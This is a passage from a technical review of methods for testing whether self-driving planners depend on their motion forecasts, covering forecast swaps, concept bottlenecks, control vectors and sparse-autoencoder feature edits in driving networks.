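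Even completely correcting a real mistake may not change the plan if the old information reaches it by another route. For example, the ego vehicle's vector may already contain traces of the other car's motion. Later layers may also compensate for a change, a complication Liu and Chen mention for their own test. Methods that delete information face a similar difficulty. Amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021) removes a property from a representation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes, but *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* notes that the original value may still be recoverable afterwards. It also found that replacing a value was more reliable than removing it, which favours the recovery test's approach.

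Two controls would make failures easier to interpret. The first is to change the other car's recent motion in the input so that the cut-in becomes obvious. If the plan still doesn't change, the tester should drop the case, because the policy isn't responding to that car. If the plan does change, the second control is to correct the forecast completely and in several layers. If that correction has no effect, the policy probably responds to the car's motion without using the forecast.

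The other control is to try the test on networks with a known structure. Researchers could train one small policy whose planner receives information about other cars only through a forecast, and another whose planner never receives the forecast. They would then apply the same edit to both. If the first network recovered in only 60% of cases, a 59% recovery rate in an unfamiliar network might indicate full dependence. If the second network recovered in 50% of cases, that 59% would be little evidence of dependence.

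### Specification of a stronger recovery test

The tester should use a fixed rule to select the cases before anyone sees an edited plan. In each scene, the tester would take the nearest vehicle that meets three conditions: two independent probes both indicate that the model's forecast of its motion is wrong, changing its motion in the input changes the ego vehicle's action, and the unedited policy goes on to collide with it or pass dangerously close.

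The main test compares the correct forecast with a random one in the same cases. The table gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation uses a standard formula for paired yes-or-no outcomes and assumes that success with the correct forecast is independent of success with the random one.

| Recovery with correct forecast | Recovery with random forecast | Cases needed |
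|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 45 |
| 60% | 45% | 176 |
| 60% | 50% | 390 |

The existing 34 cases, even pooled across three models, are too few for the easiest of these comparisons. About 200 cases per model would be a reasonable target. At the rates Jeon and colleagues found, collecting 200 recovery cases would take roughly 1,250 scenes for behaviour cloning, 1,540 for SMART and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. The stricter selection rule would require more scenes. An automatic rule makes this feasible without hand labelling.

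**Edits.** Each case would go through the following versions:

| Edit | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Write the original vector back | Check that the procedure itself doesn't alter the plan |
| Add the correct forecast and remove the mistaken one | Main test |
| The same, with present position, speed and heading held fixed | Check that the plan isn't just responding to the car's present state |
| Replace the mistaken forecast with a random one | Check that the content of the forecast matters |
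| Add a scaled difference between two real vehicles' vectors | Check that an equally large disturbance doesn't work as well |
| Move the present position and hold the forecast fixed | Measure the effect of present position alone |
| Copy the whole vector from a closely matched scene | Provide a reference for the size of the effect |

The tester should run the additive edits at several strengths, from a quarter to twice the reference value of α, and with several separately trained probes. The tester should also use validation probes to measure the completeness and selectivity of every edit.

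The main outcome should be whether the policy avoids the original danger without leaving the road or hitting anything else when it drives in simulation for four seconds with its forecast corrected at every step. If surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded motion, the corrected forecast stays true in the simulation whatever the ego vehicle does. Distance from the recorded path should count for less, partly because the other car's recorded future may reflect what the human driver did. The tester should also record the immediate change in the network's output and the ego probe's reading, to find out how well the decoded plan predicts the driving.

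**Interpretation.** The main patterns of results would have different implications:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The correct forecast improves driving more than the random forecast and the disturbance do, even with the present state held fixed | The plan depends on the forecast and uses its content |
| The decoded plan improves but the driving doesn't | The edit affects the ego probe, and there is no evidence that it affects the vehicle |
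| The improvement disappears when the present state is held fixed, although the edit is still complete | The plan depends on the car's present state, and a separate effect of the forecast remains unproven |
| Correct forecasts, random forecasts and disturbances all help equally | The original plan was easy to disrupt, and the content of the forecast made no detectable difference |
| The improvement appears only at strengths well above the reference value | The edit may be using a route that is inactive in normal driving |
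| The edit is complete and nothing changes, although the same test succeeds on a network built to use forecasts | The plan probably doesn't depend on this forecast in these scenes |
| The edit is incomplete and nothing changes | The test is inconclusive |

Many networks will probably fall between these patterns, because a plan can depend partly on a forecast and partly on other cues. In these cases, the whole-vector copy provides a baseline for the forecast edit. Suppose copying the car's whole vector removes the danger in 80% of cases, and editing only the forecast, with the present state held fixed, removes it in 40%. The forecast edit is then about half as effective as the full copy. The other half may come from the car's position and speed, or from parts of the forecast that the edit failed to change. The completeness scores would help to decide which is more likely.

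## Replacing the forecasts that one module hands to another

Many doubts about edited representations don't apply when a prediction module outputs future positions as coordinates. Overwriting the coordinates removes the old forecast completely and leaves the other car's present position unchanged. The tester doesn't need to train a probe or choose a strength α, and can let the resulting plan drive a simulated vehicle. This makes it practical to run the test on whole benchmarks instead of a few dozen selected scenes.

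### Planners with true forecasts and with none

*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) tested five planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded real-world driving. Each planner drove with three versions of the forecasts for the ten road users nearest to the ego vehicle: its usual forecasts, the true future positions, and future positions all set to zero to represent having no forecast.

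In log replay, the researchers took the true futures from the recording. In reactive simulation, they generated the true futures with the Intelligent Driver Model, the same simple car-following rule that controls the surrounding vehicles. Under this rule, those vehicles brake if the ego vehicle pulls in front of them.

The planners use forecasts in different ways:

- PDM-Closed follows fixed rules. It generates 15 candidate plans along the lane at different speeds and small sideways offsets, assumes that other road users keep a constant velocity, and picks the candidate with the best score for safety, progress and comfort.
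- DTPP builds a tree of candidate plans, forecasts how other road users would respond to each, and ranks the candidates with a learned cost function.
- GameFormer is a network that predicts the paths of all the vehicles together, including the ego vehicle, and refines them over several rounds.
- DIPP takes an initial plan from a network and adjusts it by numerical optimisation, partly to keep clear of the forecast positions.
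- GameFormer + DIPP applies the same adjustment to GameFormer's plan.

The table gives driving scores out of 100. Val14 contains 1,118 mostly ordinary scenes, and the scores here come from log replay. The 80 interPlan scenes are harder, with parked vehicles, jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic, and the researchers ran them in reactive simulation.

| Planner | Val14, usual | Val14, true | Val14, none | interPlan, usual | interPlan, true | interPlan, none |
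|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 93.8 | 41.1 | 41.9 | not run | 30.6 |
| DTPP | 64.5 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| GameFormer | 35.0 | 33.9 | 30.2 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| GameFormer + DIPP | 79.8 | 81.0 | 58.1 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| DIPP | 73.4 | 74.2 | 49.6 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |

Replacing the forecasts with zeros lowered every planner's score on Val14, by 52 points for PDM-Closed and by more than 20 for the two planners that use DIPP, so these plans depend causally on the forecasts. But replacing them with true forecasts raised no score by more than 1.2 points, and it lowered DTPP's by 11. In reactive simulation on Val14, the largest gain was 1.4 points.

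Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the planners fail to use predictions effectively. This fairly describes the results with the true forecasts, but it would be wrong to infer that the planners ignore their forecasts.

The size of the fall with zeros is harder to interpret. The paper describes this step as masking the forecasts out, but if any planner treats the zeros as coordinates, it receives a false forecast that puts ten road users in one place, and that causes part of the fall.

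Averaging over a whole benchmark also makes recovery harder to detect, because scenes where the usual forecast was already good enough dilute any improvement elsewhere. The interPlan averages are also noisy. A single scene that goes from 0 to 100 moves the average by 1.25 points, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest of GameFormer's three scores.

A planner can make good use of true forecasts and still get a lower total score. With true forecasts, DTPP's total on interPlan fell from 37.3 to 25.1, although it did significantly better on the measures of collisions and time to collision. The total also rewards progress, comfort and lane changes towards the goal, among other things. DTPP apparently used the true forecasts to avoid other road users but drove worse in other respects.

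### Why the true forecasts helped so little

Distelzweig and colleagues blame a shortage of good candidate plans. If the ego vehicle has to change lanes and no candidate plan does so, even exact forecasts of where the other cars will be are of little use.

To examine this, they had several learned planners generate 15 candidates each and used PDM-Closed's scoring rule to choose among them. On interPlan, the purely learned candidates scored between 1.0 and 35.2, while PDM-Closed's own candidates scored 41.9. The researchers then extended PDM-Closed with candidates that follow neighbouring lanes. With 60 candidates, the extended version scored 63.7 on interPlan, compared with 43.0 for the original version with the same number.

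Better candidates clearly improve driving on interPlan, but this doesn't show that poor candidates stopped the true forecasts from helping. Repeating the swap with the wider set of candidates would test that explanation directly. If the explanation is right, true forecasts should help more once a lane change is available, but the paper doesn't report this experiment.

A shortage of candidate plans also explains an unchanged score better than a lower one. DTPP's score fell with true forecasts, and its learned cost function is an obvious possible cause. The function learned to rank plans with forecasts from DTPP's own network, so true forecasts may be unfamiliar input. Distelzweig and colleagues mention the cost function as a possible limitation but deliberately look for a cause that the planners share.

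Some planners have a source of information besides the forecasts. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes a planner that, like DIPP, starts from controls suggested by a network and then improves them. When the researchers replaced its learned forecasts with a model in which every vehicle keeps its speed and rate of turn, driving became only moderately less safe and less accurate. They attribute the limited decline to the suggested controls, which the planner still received, so this planner is a mixture in the first section's terms.

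### Pairing predictors with planners

A tester can connect several predictors to the same planner instead of overwriting one planner's forecasts. *Closing the Loop* does this in log replay, using 50 nuPlan scenes chosen because the ego vehicle and another road user were heading for the same point and would have reached it within three seconds of each other.

The study tested three learned predictors (MTR, Wayformer and Autobot) and a smaller version of each. It also tested a kinematic predictor, which extrapolates each road user's current motion and ignores the road layout, and an oracle, which replays the recording.

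Both planners compute plans by numerical optimisation. MPCC considers only the most probable forecast for each road user. RBMPCC prepares a separate plan for each of several possible futures. These plans all start the same way, so RBMPCC can wait to choose between them until it is clearer what the other road user is doing.

The error in the table is the average distance between a road user's true path and the closest of six forecasts, measured during the simulations. Driving scores run from 0 to 1.

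| Predictor | Error (m) | MPCC score | MPCC collisions | RBMPCC score | RBMPCC collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 | 0.693 | 10% | 0.836 | 4% |
| MTR | 0.94 | 0.697 | 12% | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
| Autobot | 1.07 | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.18 | 0.580 | 14% | 0.805 | 4% |
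| Kinematic | 1.52 (2.93 with a single forecast) | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

Among the learned predictors, greater accuracy did not consistently come with better driving. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the table, is about 0.6 with RBMPCC and 0.5 with MPCC, but with six predictors neither is distinguishable from chance. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and slightly larger errors, yet it had the higher driving score with RBMPCC. Their collision rates were 2% and 8%, a difference of three scenes.

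The kinematic predictor is crude and made by far the largest errors, yet with MPCC its overall score matched or beat that of every learned predictor. It tied with MTR and MTR-Mini and scored below the oracle, although the paper describes it as the best performer. It also had the highest collision rate, nine scenes out of 50.

A likely reason is that its forecasts are stable. The study measured how far the forecast position for a given moment shifts from one time step to the next, relative to the road user's speed. This was about 1 for the kinematic predictor, 2.6 to 3.2 for the MTR and Wayformer models, and 5.5 to 6.1 for the Autobot models. If the most probable forecast keeps switching between "turns" and "goes straight on", MPCC has to keep changing its plan. A test that corrects the forecast at a single moment would miss this dependence.

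MPCC and RBMPCC both scored highest with the oracle's forecasts, whereas DTPP did not score highest with true forecasts. Neither MPCC nor RBMPCC was trained on a particular predictor's output, so a perfect forecast doesn't depart from what they were trained on. PDM-Closed, which also uses fixed rules, scored slightly higher with true forecasts. These results are consistent with the suspicion about DTPP's cost function, but they come from different systems and scenes.

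Improving the planner still raised the score more than improving the forecasts. With MTR's forecasts, replacing MPCC with RBMPCC raised the score from 0.697 to 0.818. Keeping MPCC but giving it perfect forecasts raised the score only to 0.746, and the ego vehicle still collided in six of the 50 scenes.

### What a true future gives away

A recorded future is a questionable standard for judging forecasts, because the other drivers were reacting to the recorded ego vehicle. Their movements therefore contain hints about what its driver did.

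Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second and another car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed. After one second, the human driver of the ego vehicle sees a pedestrian and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The driver behind brakes equally hard one second later. The table gives the positions after four seconds, measured from where the ego vehicle started.

| | Ego vehicle | Following car |
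|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 46.5 m | 34 m |
| If neither had braked | 60 m | 40 m |

Now suppose a planner fails to detect the pedestrian, plans to keep its speed and receives a forecast that puts the following car at 40 metres. The tester corrects the forecast to 34 metres and the plan changes to braking. This isn't a successful recovery, even though the new plan is safer and closer to the recorded path, because a car slowing down behind the ego vehicle is no reason for the ego vehicle to slow down. The planner may have learned from recordings that following cars slow when the ego vehicle does, and used the corrected forecast as a clue to what the human driver did. This clue would not exist on the road, because the following driver wouldn't brake until the ego vehicle had.

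Even a planner that has learned nothing can benefit from being given the recorded paths of other road users instead of forecasts. Unless the human driver crashed, the driver's recorded path never collides with those paths, so a collision check against them can't reject it. The check may still reject other plans that the surrounding drivers would have made room for.

The hint should be most useful in open-loop evaluation, which scores plans by their similarity to the human's path. In Distelzweig and colleagues' open-loop results, true forecasts changed the scores of GameFormer and the two DIPP planners by at most 0.6 points. They raised PDM-Closed's score from 42.5 to 47.0 and lowered DTPP's from 67.1 to 32.5. The learned planners evidently didn't use the hint much, but a planner trained with true futures as input might.

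*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of forecast that take the ego vehicle's plan into account. A conditional forecast, p(others | plan), describes what other drivers do in recordings where the ego vehicle happened to follow that plan. A planner choosing what to do needs a forecast under an imposed plan, p(others | do(plan)), which describes what other drivers would do if the ego vehicle followed the plan regardless of how they behaved.

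The two can differ greatly. Suppose that at a certain junction the other driver yields 30% of the time. Human drivers of the ego vehicle go first 90% of the time when the other driver yields and 10% of the time when the other driver doesn't. Among recordings in which the ego vehicle went first, the other driver yielded in 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. But if a planner always goes first and the other drivers don't adapt, they still yield only 30% of the time.

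Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka demonstrate the danger with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car approaches at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the human-driven car has the right of way. The robot car plans to accelerate hard and go first. The conditional forecast predicts that the human-driven car always yields and the cars never collide. When the researchers made the robot car follow this plan in 10,000 simulated trials, the human-driven car sometimes didn't yield, and when it did, it started braking much later. Under the simulation's normal rules, a slower car rarely accelerates like this unless the other has already given way, so the conditional forecast treats the acceleration as evidence of yielding.

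Standard accuracy tests favour conditional forecasts because the ego vehicle's recorded path was a reaction to other drivers. To detect this problem, the researchers examined Trajectron++, a predictor that can take the ego vehicle's future path as input. They divided a six-second path into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the forecasts for the first two seconds. They used Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over all combinations of the other parts.

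Other drivers can't react to movements that haven't happened yet, so the second and third parts should contribute nothing. But they reduced the average error by 4.9 and 4.4 millimetres, against 14.8 for the first part. These amounts are tiny, but the two later parts together contributed almost two thirds as much as the first. When the researchers blocked the input channel responsible for the leak, both contributions fell to about zero. Yet the version with the leak looked better on a standard likelihood score, improving it by 13.4% over a version without the ego path, compared with 4.8% for the corrected version.

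In a recovery test, the right replacement for a forecast is the future that would follow from the model's own plan. Log replay avoids this requirement only because its simulated drivers never react, so their future is the same under every plan. Drivers do react in reactive simulation, but the test then relies on the Intelligent Driver Model to predict how. A forecast that is right for one plan may also be wrong for the next plan the system considers.

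A simple control is to correct the forecasts for vehicles ahead and vehicles behind in separate runs. If correcting only the forecasts for vehicles behind makes the planner brake for something in front, it is probably using the hint. The same control would suit the recovery tests by Jeon and colleagues, which also take their correct forecasts from recordings.

Forecasts can also change too little when a different plan is imposed. *Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene* (2026) examines networks that forecast what the ego vehicle's camera will record if the vehicle follows a given plan. When the researchers gave a network called Epona a plan at half the original speed, its simulated camera covered roughly the planned distance, but the distance to the scene ahead changed only about a quarter as much as in real video. If a planner used these forecasts to compare plans, slowing down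 would appear to keep the vehicle hardly any further from a parked car.

### Removing a forecast and replacing it

End-to-end networks such as UniAD and VAD also produce forecasts that an engineer can inspect. Before overwriting them, a tester has to check what the planning stage receives. If it receives the vectors that the network decodes into forecast paths, rather than the paths themselves, changing the paths has no effect on the plan.

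Developers more often remove the forecasting part, retrain the network and compare scores. This kind of ablation measures how useful the part is. It doesn't test whether the original network's plans depend on its forecasts, because retraining produces a different network that may have learned to plan without them. The result can also suggest a dependence that doesn't exist. In a parallel design like that of Weng and colleagues, forecasting helps to train the shared scene features, so removing it may harm the plans even though the planner never used a forecast.

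The network in *ReDrive* (2026) predicts future scenes only during training. Its developers remove the predictor before the network drives, so there is no forecast to replace.

*Future-Aware End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents SeerDrive, a network that predicts how the scene will look from above four seconds later and gives that prediction to its planner. It then revises the predicted scene and the plan in turn. SeerDrive scored 88.9 on NAVSIM, 87.9 without the predicted scene, and 87.1 with neither the predicted scene nor the revisions. The one-point drop without the predicted scene suggests that it helps the planner. The paper doesn't report what happens when a trained SeerDrive receives a corrected scene or a wrong one.

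Experiments that disable parts of existing networks have given mixed results. In *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), removing the motion-forecasting module clearly worsened closed-loop driving in tests on networks including UniAD and VAD. *MAP* (2025) reports that disabling the outputs of a baseline network's modules made its plans only marginally worse, and suggests that the network didn't use those outputs well. Both studies removed information instead of replacing mistaken forecasts with correct ones.

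### Swapping predicted scenes in a trained network

In *ForeDrive*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report both an ablation and a replacement test. ForeDrive uses one front-camera image to predict representations of the scene one, two, three and four seconds ahead, and its planner combines them with that of the present scene. For the replacement test, the researchers kept one trained version of the network fixed and changed only the predicted representations while it planned in 12,147 NAVSIM scenes.

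| Future scenes supplied to the planner | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| True future scenes | 89.6 |
| The network's own predictions | 89.4 |
| Its predictions with the four times shuffled | 89.4 |
| Its predictions with three quarters of each removed | 89.0 |
| None (zeros) | 88.0 |
| The present scene repeated | 87.0 |
| Predictions from a different scene | 87.0 |

A version trained without predicted scenes scored 88.9, half a point below the full model. Replacing the predictions with zeros in the trained full model lowered its score by 1.4 points, and replacing them with another scene's predictions lowered it by 2.4. The trained planner thus depends on the predictions more than the comparison with the retrained version suggests.

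The predictions from a different scene act as a random-label control, since they are realistic but wrong. They did more harm than zeros. With zeros, the ego vehicle made less progress and left the drivable area more often, but its time-to-collision score rose slightly, from 95.4 to 95.9. With another scene's predictions, that score fell to 93.2, so the content of the predictions affects safety.

Shuffling the times did not change any part of the score. A car that cuts in after one second calls for a different plan from a car that cuts in after four, so a planner that used the timing should have done worse. Wang, Gu and colleagues conclude that the planner uses the predictions as general context. They add that the predictions are overly smooth, which weakens the test, because shuffling matters less if the four predicted scenes look alike.

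Giving the planner the true future scenes instead of predicted ones raised the score by only 0.2 points. The researchers' explanation is that the planner learned to work with the predictor's smoother output, so the true scenes are unlike the inputs it was trained on. This resembles the suspicion about DTPP, and it means a small gain is weak evidence that a planner doesn't depend on its forecasts.

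The gain is small even though these true futures give an unusually strong hint about the human driver's path. They come from the recorded vehicle's own front camera, so if the driver turned left, the scene four seconds later shows the street on the left. Predicted scenes contain some of the same information. A small separate network trained to estimate the driver's path from ForeDrive's predicted scenes had an average error of 1.55 metres, compared with 2.31 metres from the present scene.

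ForeDrive's plans may therefore depend on the predicted scenes mainly because those scenes indicate where the ego vehicle is likely to go. Testing whether the plans depend on forecasts of surrounding vehicles would require moving a single vehicle within the predicted scene and leaving the viewpoint and everything else unchanged.

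## Changing other internal features and concepts of driving models

An explicit forecast is easy to overwrite because each number in it has a known meaning. Some networks are designed to base their decisions on named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", which are just as easy to overwrite. In networks without named concepts, researchers search for meaningful features after training and strengthen or weaken them. Few of these experiments change a forecast, so most provide only indirect evidence of whether plans depend on forecasts.

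### Correcting a named concept

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained networks that work in two stages. The first stage, *g*, predicts a list of concepts *c* from the input *x*. The second stage, *f*, computes the answer *y* from the concepts alone:

*c* = *g*(*x*), *y* = *f*(*c*)

One of Koh and colleagues' tasks was grading knee x-rays using concepts such as bone spurs. If the network misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that concept, and the network then recomputes the grade. They found that such corrections made the answers significantly more accurate.

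Correcting a concept works like a recovery test on a forecast, and it replaces the old value as cleanly as overwriting explicit coordinates does. The network is also a chain by design, because the input can affect the answer only through the concepts. A driving network built this way could include the concept "the car on the left will be in this lane in two seconds", which a tester could correct whenever it was wrong.

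The design doesn't guarantee that every concept matters, since *f* may give some of them almost no weight. If the network outputs a probability instead of a yes or no, small differences in a concept's value, such as between 0.61 and 0.64, can also carry unrelated information that *f* has learned to use. Overwriting the value with 1 removes that information too, so a changed answer isn't always a response to the named concept.

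### How CW-Net puts concepts into a planner

CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), developed by researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional, applies a similar idea to a real vehicle. *Nature* published their study in September 2026. The preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024), describes the method and the tests in detail.

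The original planner generates 146 candidate trajectories, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the one with the highest score. It learned to score them from 80 hours of expert driving. CW-Net replaces the final scoring layer with a classifier that computes a value for each concept for each candidate, and a new scoring layer that ranks the candidates using only those values.

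Kenny and colleagues trained the classifier and the scoring layer together and left the rest of the network unchanged. The classifier learned to match concept labels in the data, and the scoring layer learned to pick the same trajectory as the original planner.

They used two sets of concepts:

- The first has eight: turning left, turning right, going straight, slow, stopped, approaching a stopped vehicle, at an intersection, and within 3 metres of another vehicle.
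- The second has ten: slow, stopped, fast, following another vehicle, in a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone, and close to a stop sign, traffic light, intersection, pedestrian or cyclist.

These concepts describe the present. "Approaching a stopped vehicle" comes closest to a forecast, because it implies that the gap is closing, but it doesn't involve estimating where a moving vehicle will go. The planner may still contain forecasts, since its scene encoder came from a network pretrained to predict the motion of several road users, but a tester couldn't read or correct them in the concept layer.

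In simulation on nuPlan, CW-Net drove almost exactly like the original planner. The largest difference on any measure, calculated from the published table, was 1.3%. For example, 80.7% of CW-Net's runs that started from a standstill had no at-fault collision, compared with 80.3% for the original.

The concept classifier was much less accurate. Averaged over the concepts, its precision was 23% and its recall 77%, so it usually detected a concept that was present but also raised many false alarms. For "approaching a stopped vehicle", four out of five detections were wrong. For "close to cyclist", its F1 score rounded to 0.00.

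Accurate driving with such inaccurate concepts suggests that the concept values carry information beyond the named concepts, probably including a good deal about each trajectory. Most of the labels describe the scene, such as whether there is an intersection, so they are the same for all 146 candidates. The scoring layer needs values that differ between candidates to rank them, and its ranking accuracy on held-out data was 94–95%.

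### Three stops on a test track

Kenny and colleagues then installed CW-Net in a Motional vehicle, where a safety driver could see the concept values on a display. In three situations, the driver changed their explanation of what the vehicle was doing.

In the first, the vehicle kept stopping shortly before a pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver assumed the zone was the reason. The display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the vehicle away from some parked cars, the value fell and the vehicle set off again. This test used a different version of the system, in which the original planner drives and the concept classifier runs alongside it without influencing the driving. The concept values could therefore only be correlated with the stop. Moving the vehicle also changed its position relative to everything else nearby.

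In the second, the vehicle stopped next to a traffic cone, and the value for "approaching a stopped vehicle" peaked just before the stop, although no other vehicle was there. The researchers removed the cone, and the vehicle stopped in the same place with nearly the same pattern of speed and concept values. This is good evidence that the cone didn't cause the stop, but weaker evidence that the concept did, because a fault elsewhere in the planner could have produced both the stop and the concept value.

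In the third case, the vehicle always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and became more cautious. A later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit them. Rule-based safety systems overruled the planner. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes this as emergency braking that started when the vehicle got too close.

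The driver was right to be cautious, but the concept value alone couldn't have shown what was wrong. A classifier this inaccurate on cyclists could give a low value even if the planner responded to them. The case also shows that when a backup system can stop the vehicle, testers running forecast tests in complete vehicles need to record the planner's own output as well as the vehicle's movement. Otherwise, they may credit the planner with a stop it didn't plan.

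In an online study, 120 participants watched videos of the three situations and rated their agreement with the driver's original, mistaken explanation from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.37 among those who saw the concepts and 5.46 among those who saw a generic statement about how the car had learned to drive. Seeing the concepts evidently made people doubt a wrong explanation, which is useful, but the study didn't test what caused the stops.

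### Would correcting the concept have changed the plan?

A direct test in the cone case would set the concept "approaching a stopped vehicle" to its correct, low value, leave the scene unchanged, and check whether the planner still chose to stop. Kenny and colleagues don't report such a test. Their experiments changed the vehicle's surroundings and observed the concept values.

The test might not work as expected, because CW-Net scores candidates separately. Suppose the scoring layer multiplied each concept value by a fixed weight and added the results. If the tester gave one concept the same value for all 146 candidates, that concept would add the same amount to every score, so setting it to "present" or "absent" would lead to the same choice. The real scoring layer is a small nonlinear network, in which one concept can alter the effect of another. A correction could therefore change the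 choice, but only an experiment would show whether it does.

Tomov (2026) overstates the role of concepts in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an account for Motional, by claiming that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. In the cyclist case, a backup system did the braking. The preprint also mentions a fourth situation, which the researchers left out of their results, where the vehicle braked for no apparent reason while the concept "approaching a stopped vehicle" was active. Further analysis traced the braking to a failure in the part that generates candidate trajectories.

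The concepts determine which of the 146 candidate trajectories the planner picks, but they don't affect which trajectories are candidates, so changing them can't make the planner pick one outside that set. Distelzweig and colleagues suspected a similar limit when true forecasts hardly improved the planners they tested.

### Control vectors

Tas and Wagner (2025), in *Words in Motion*, changed the internal states of motion transformers, which are networks that forecast where road users will go. They began with pairs of opposite features, such as speeding up and slowing down, and found the direction *v* that leads from the network's internal states for one to its states for the other. Adding this control vector to a state *h* gives

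*h′* = *h* + τ*v*

where τ sets the strength. A positive τ pushes the forecast towards one of the opposites and a negative τ towards the other. The changed forecasts remained physically feasible.

The formula resembles Jeon and colleagues' probe-based correction, but the control vector comes from differences between internal states instead of a classifier's weights. The vector also specifies a direction of change, such as "faster", rather than a particular future position.

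These experiments change forecasts, but the networks have no planner, so the results can't show whether a plan depends on the forecast. To test this, a tester could pass the changed forecasts to a separate planner. For a recovery test, the tester would adjust τ until the forecast matched the other car's recorded motion. Tas and Wagner found that refining control vectors with sparse autoencoders made the forecast change more nearly in proportion to τ, which would make this adjustment easier.

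Control vectors would be most useful in a network that passes its forecasts to its planner as internal states, because a tester can overwrite the forecasts directly when they are explicit coordinates.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes, concept labels and control vectors all require the researcher to choose a quantity in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a set of features from the network's activity without labels. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing, whereas a single number in the original network often varies with several unrelated things.

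The autoencoder is a small extra network. It converts a vector *x* from the driving network into a list of feature values *z* and then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*_enc *x*)), *x̂* = *W*_dec *z*

*W*_enc and *W*_dec are learned matrices. TopK keeps only the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training makes the rebuilt vector *x̂* as close as possible to *x*. Because only a few features can be active at once, each has to represent a pattern that recurs in the data.

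Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied this method to a planner they had built. The planner receives one front-camera image, four seconds of the ego vehicle's past motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). It combines these into a vector of 384 numbers, uses that vector to generate 50 candidate trajectories, and chooses the one with the lowest predicted error. The autoencoder has 384 features, of which at most 24 can be active at a time.

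To turn up feature *i*, the researchers replaced its value with

*z*ᵢ′ = max(0, *z*ᵢ + α*s*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ reflects how much the feature normally varies and α was 0, 0.5, 1 or 2. They then rebuilt the planner's vector from the changed list and let the planner finish. They did this for each of the 340 features that were ever active in the validation data, mostly in the 64 scenes where the feature was most active.

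The feature with the strongest reliable effect on braking increased it by 0.72 standard deviations, and the direction was the same in every scene. Another feature moved the end of the planned path sideways by 0.43 standard deviations, in the same direction in 95% of scenes. These plans depend causally on the vector the researchers edited, as expected, because the planner generates all its candidates from that vector.

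It is harder to tell whether the effects belong to particular features. In a network whose output varies smoothly, a small push in almost any fixed direction may change braking fairly consistently. Gagvani and colleagues ranked hundreds of features on several measures and reported the best, without comparing them with random directions of the same length. They used random controls in a separate experiment, where a small added network used the features to choose better among the planner's candidates. The added network reduced the planner's error by 3.44% with the features, 2.74% with the original vector, and 2.86% with an encoder that started from random weights.

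A feature's usual associations poorly predicted the effect of changing it. The strongest braking feature belongs to a group that is most active when the vehicle drives straight at high speed, and in the group's most typical scenes the planner brakes slightly less than average. For 57% of features, the correlation with braking in unedited scenes had the same sign as the effect of turning the feature up, where chance would give about 50%. For path curvature, the signs agreed for only 40% of features.

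Gagvani and colleagues also edited the camera images, for instance by turning a green traffic light red or adding a stop sign or pedestrian. They measured how much each feature responded to the edit and compared this with how turning up the feature changed braking. Among the most responsive features, the two had the same sign 61% of the time and a correlation of 0.172, so a feature's response to the image explains only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. The researchers note that some visually responsive features don't translate cleanly into braking.

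None of the features is known to represent a forecast. The four main groups separate slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. When the researchers ran the same images with different route instructions and past ego motion, those two inputs accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the features, independently of the image. That share depends partly on the combinations they chose, but it suggests that much of what the planner represents concerns the ego vehicle. The edited images also didn't include a car about to cut in.

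### Switching features off

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied features that do concern another vehicle. They trained sparse autoencoders on two existing planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS scores each candidate trajectory separately for collisions, progress, staying on the road, traffic lights and other criteria. The autoencoder they chose for GTRS sits just before these scores and has 256 features, of which up to 64 can be active at once.

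Motzkus and Bernhard interpreted the features by looking at the scenes in which each was most active. Several responded to a car in front and differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. To measure a feature's influence, they set it to its average value and recorded how far each score changed. The "car ahead" features affected all the scores, including the one for traffic lights. They suspect that the model learned a correlation, since a car close in front often means there is an intersection or a red light.

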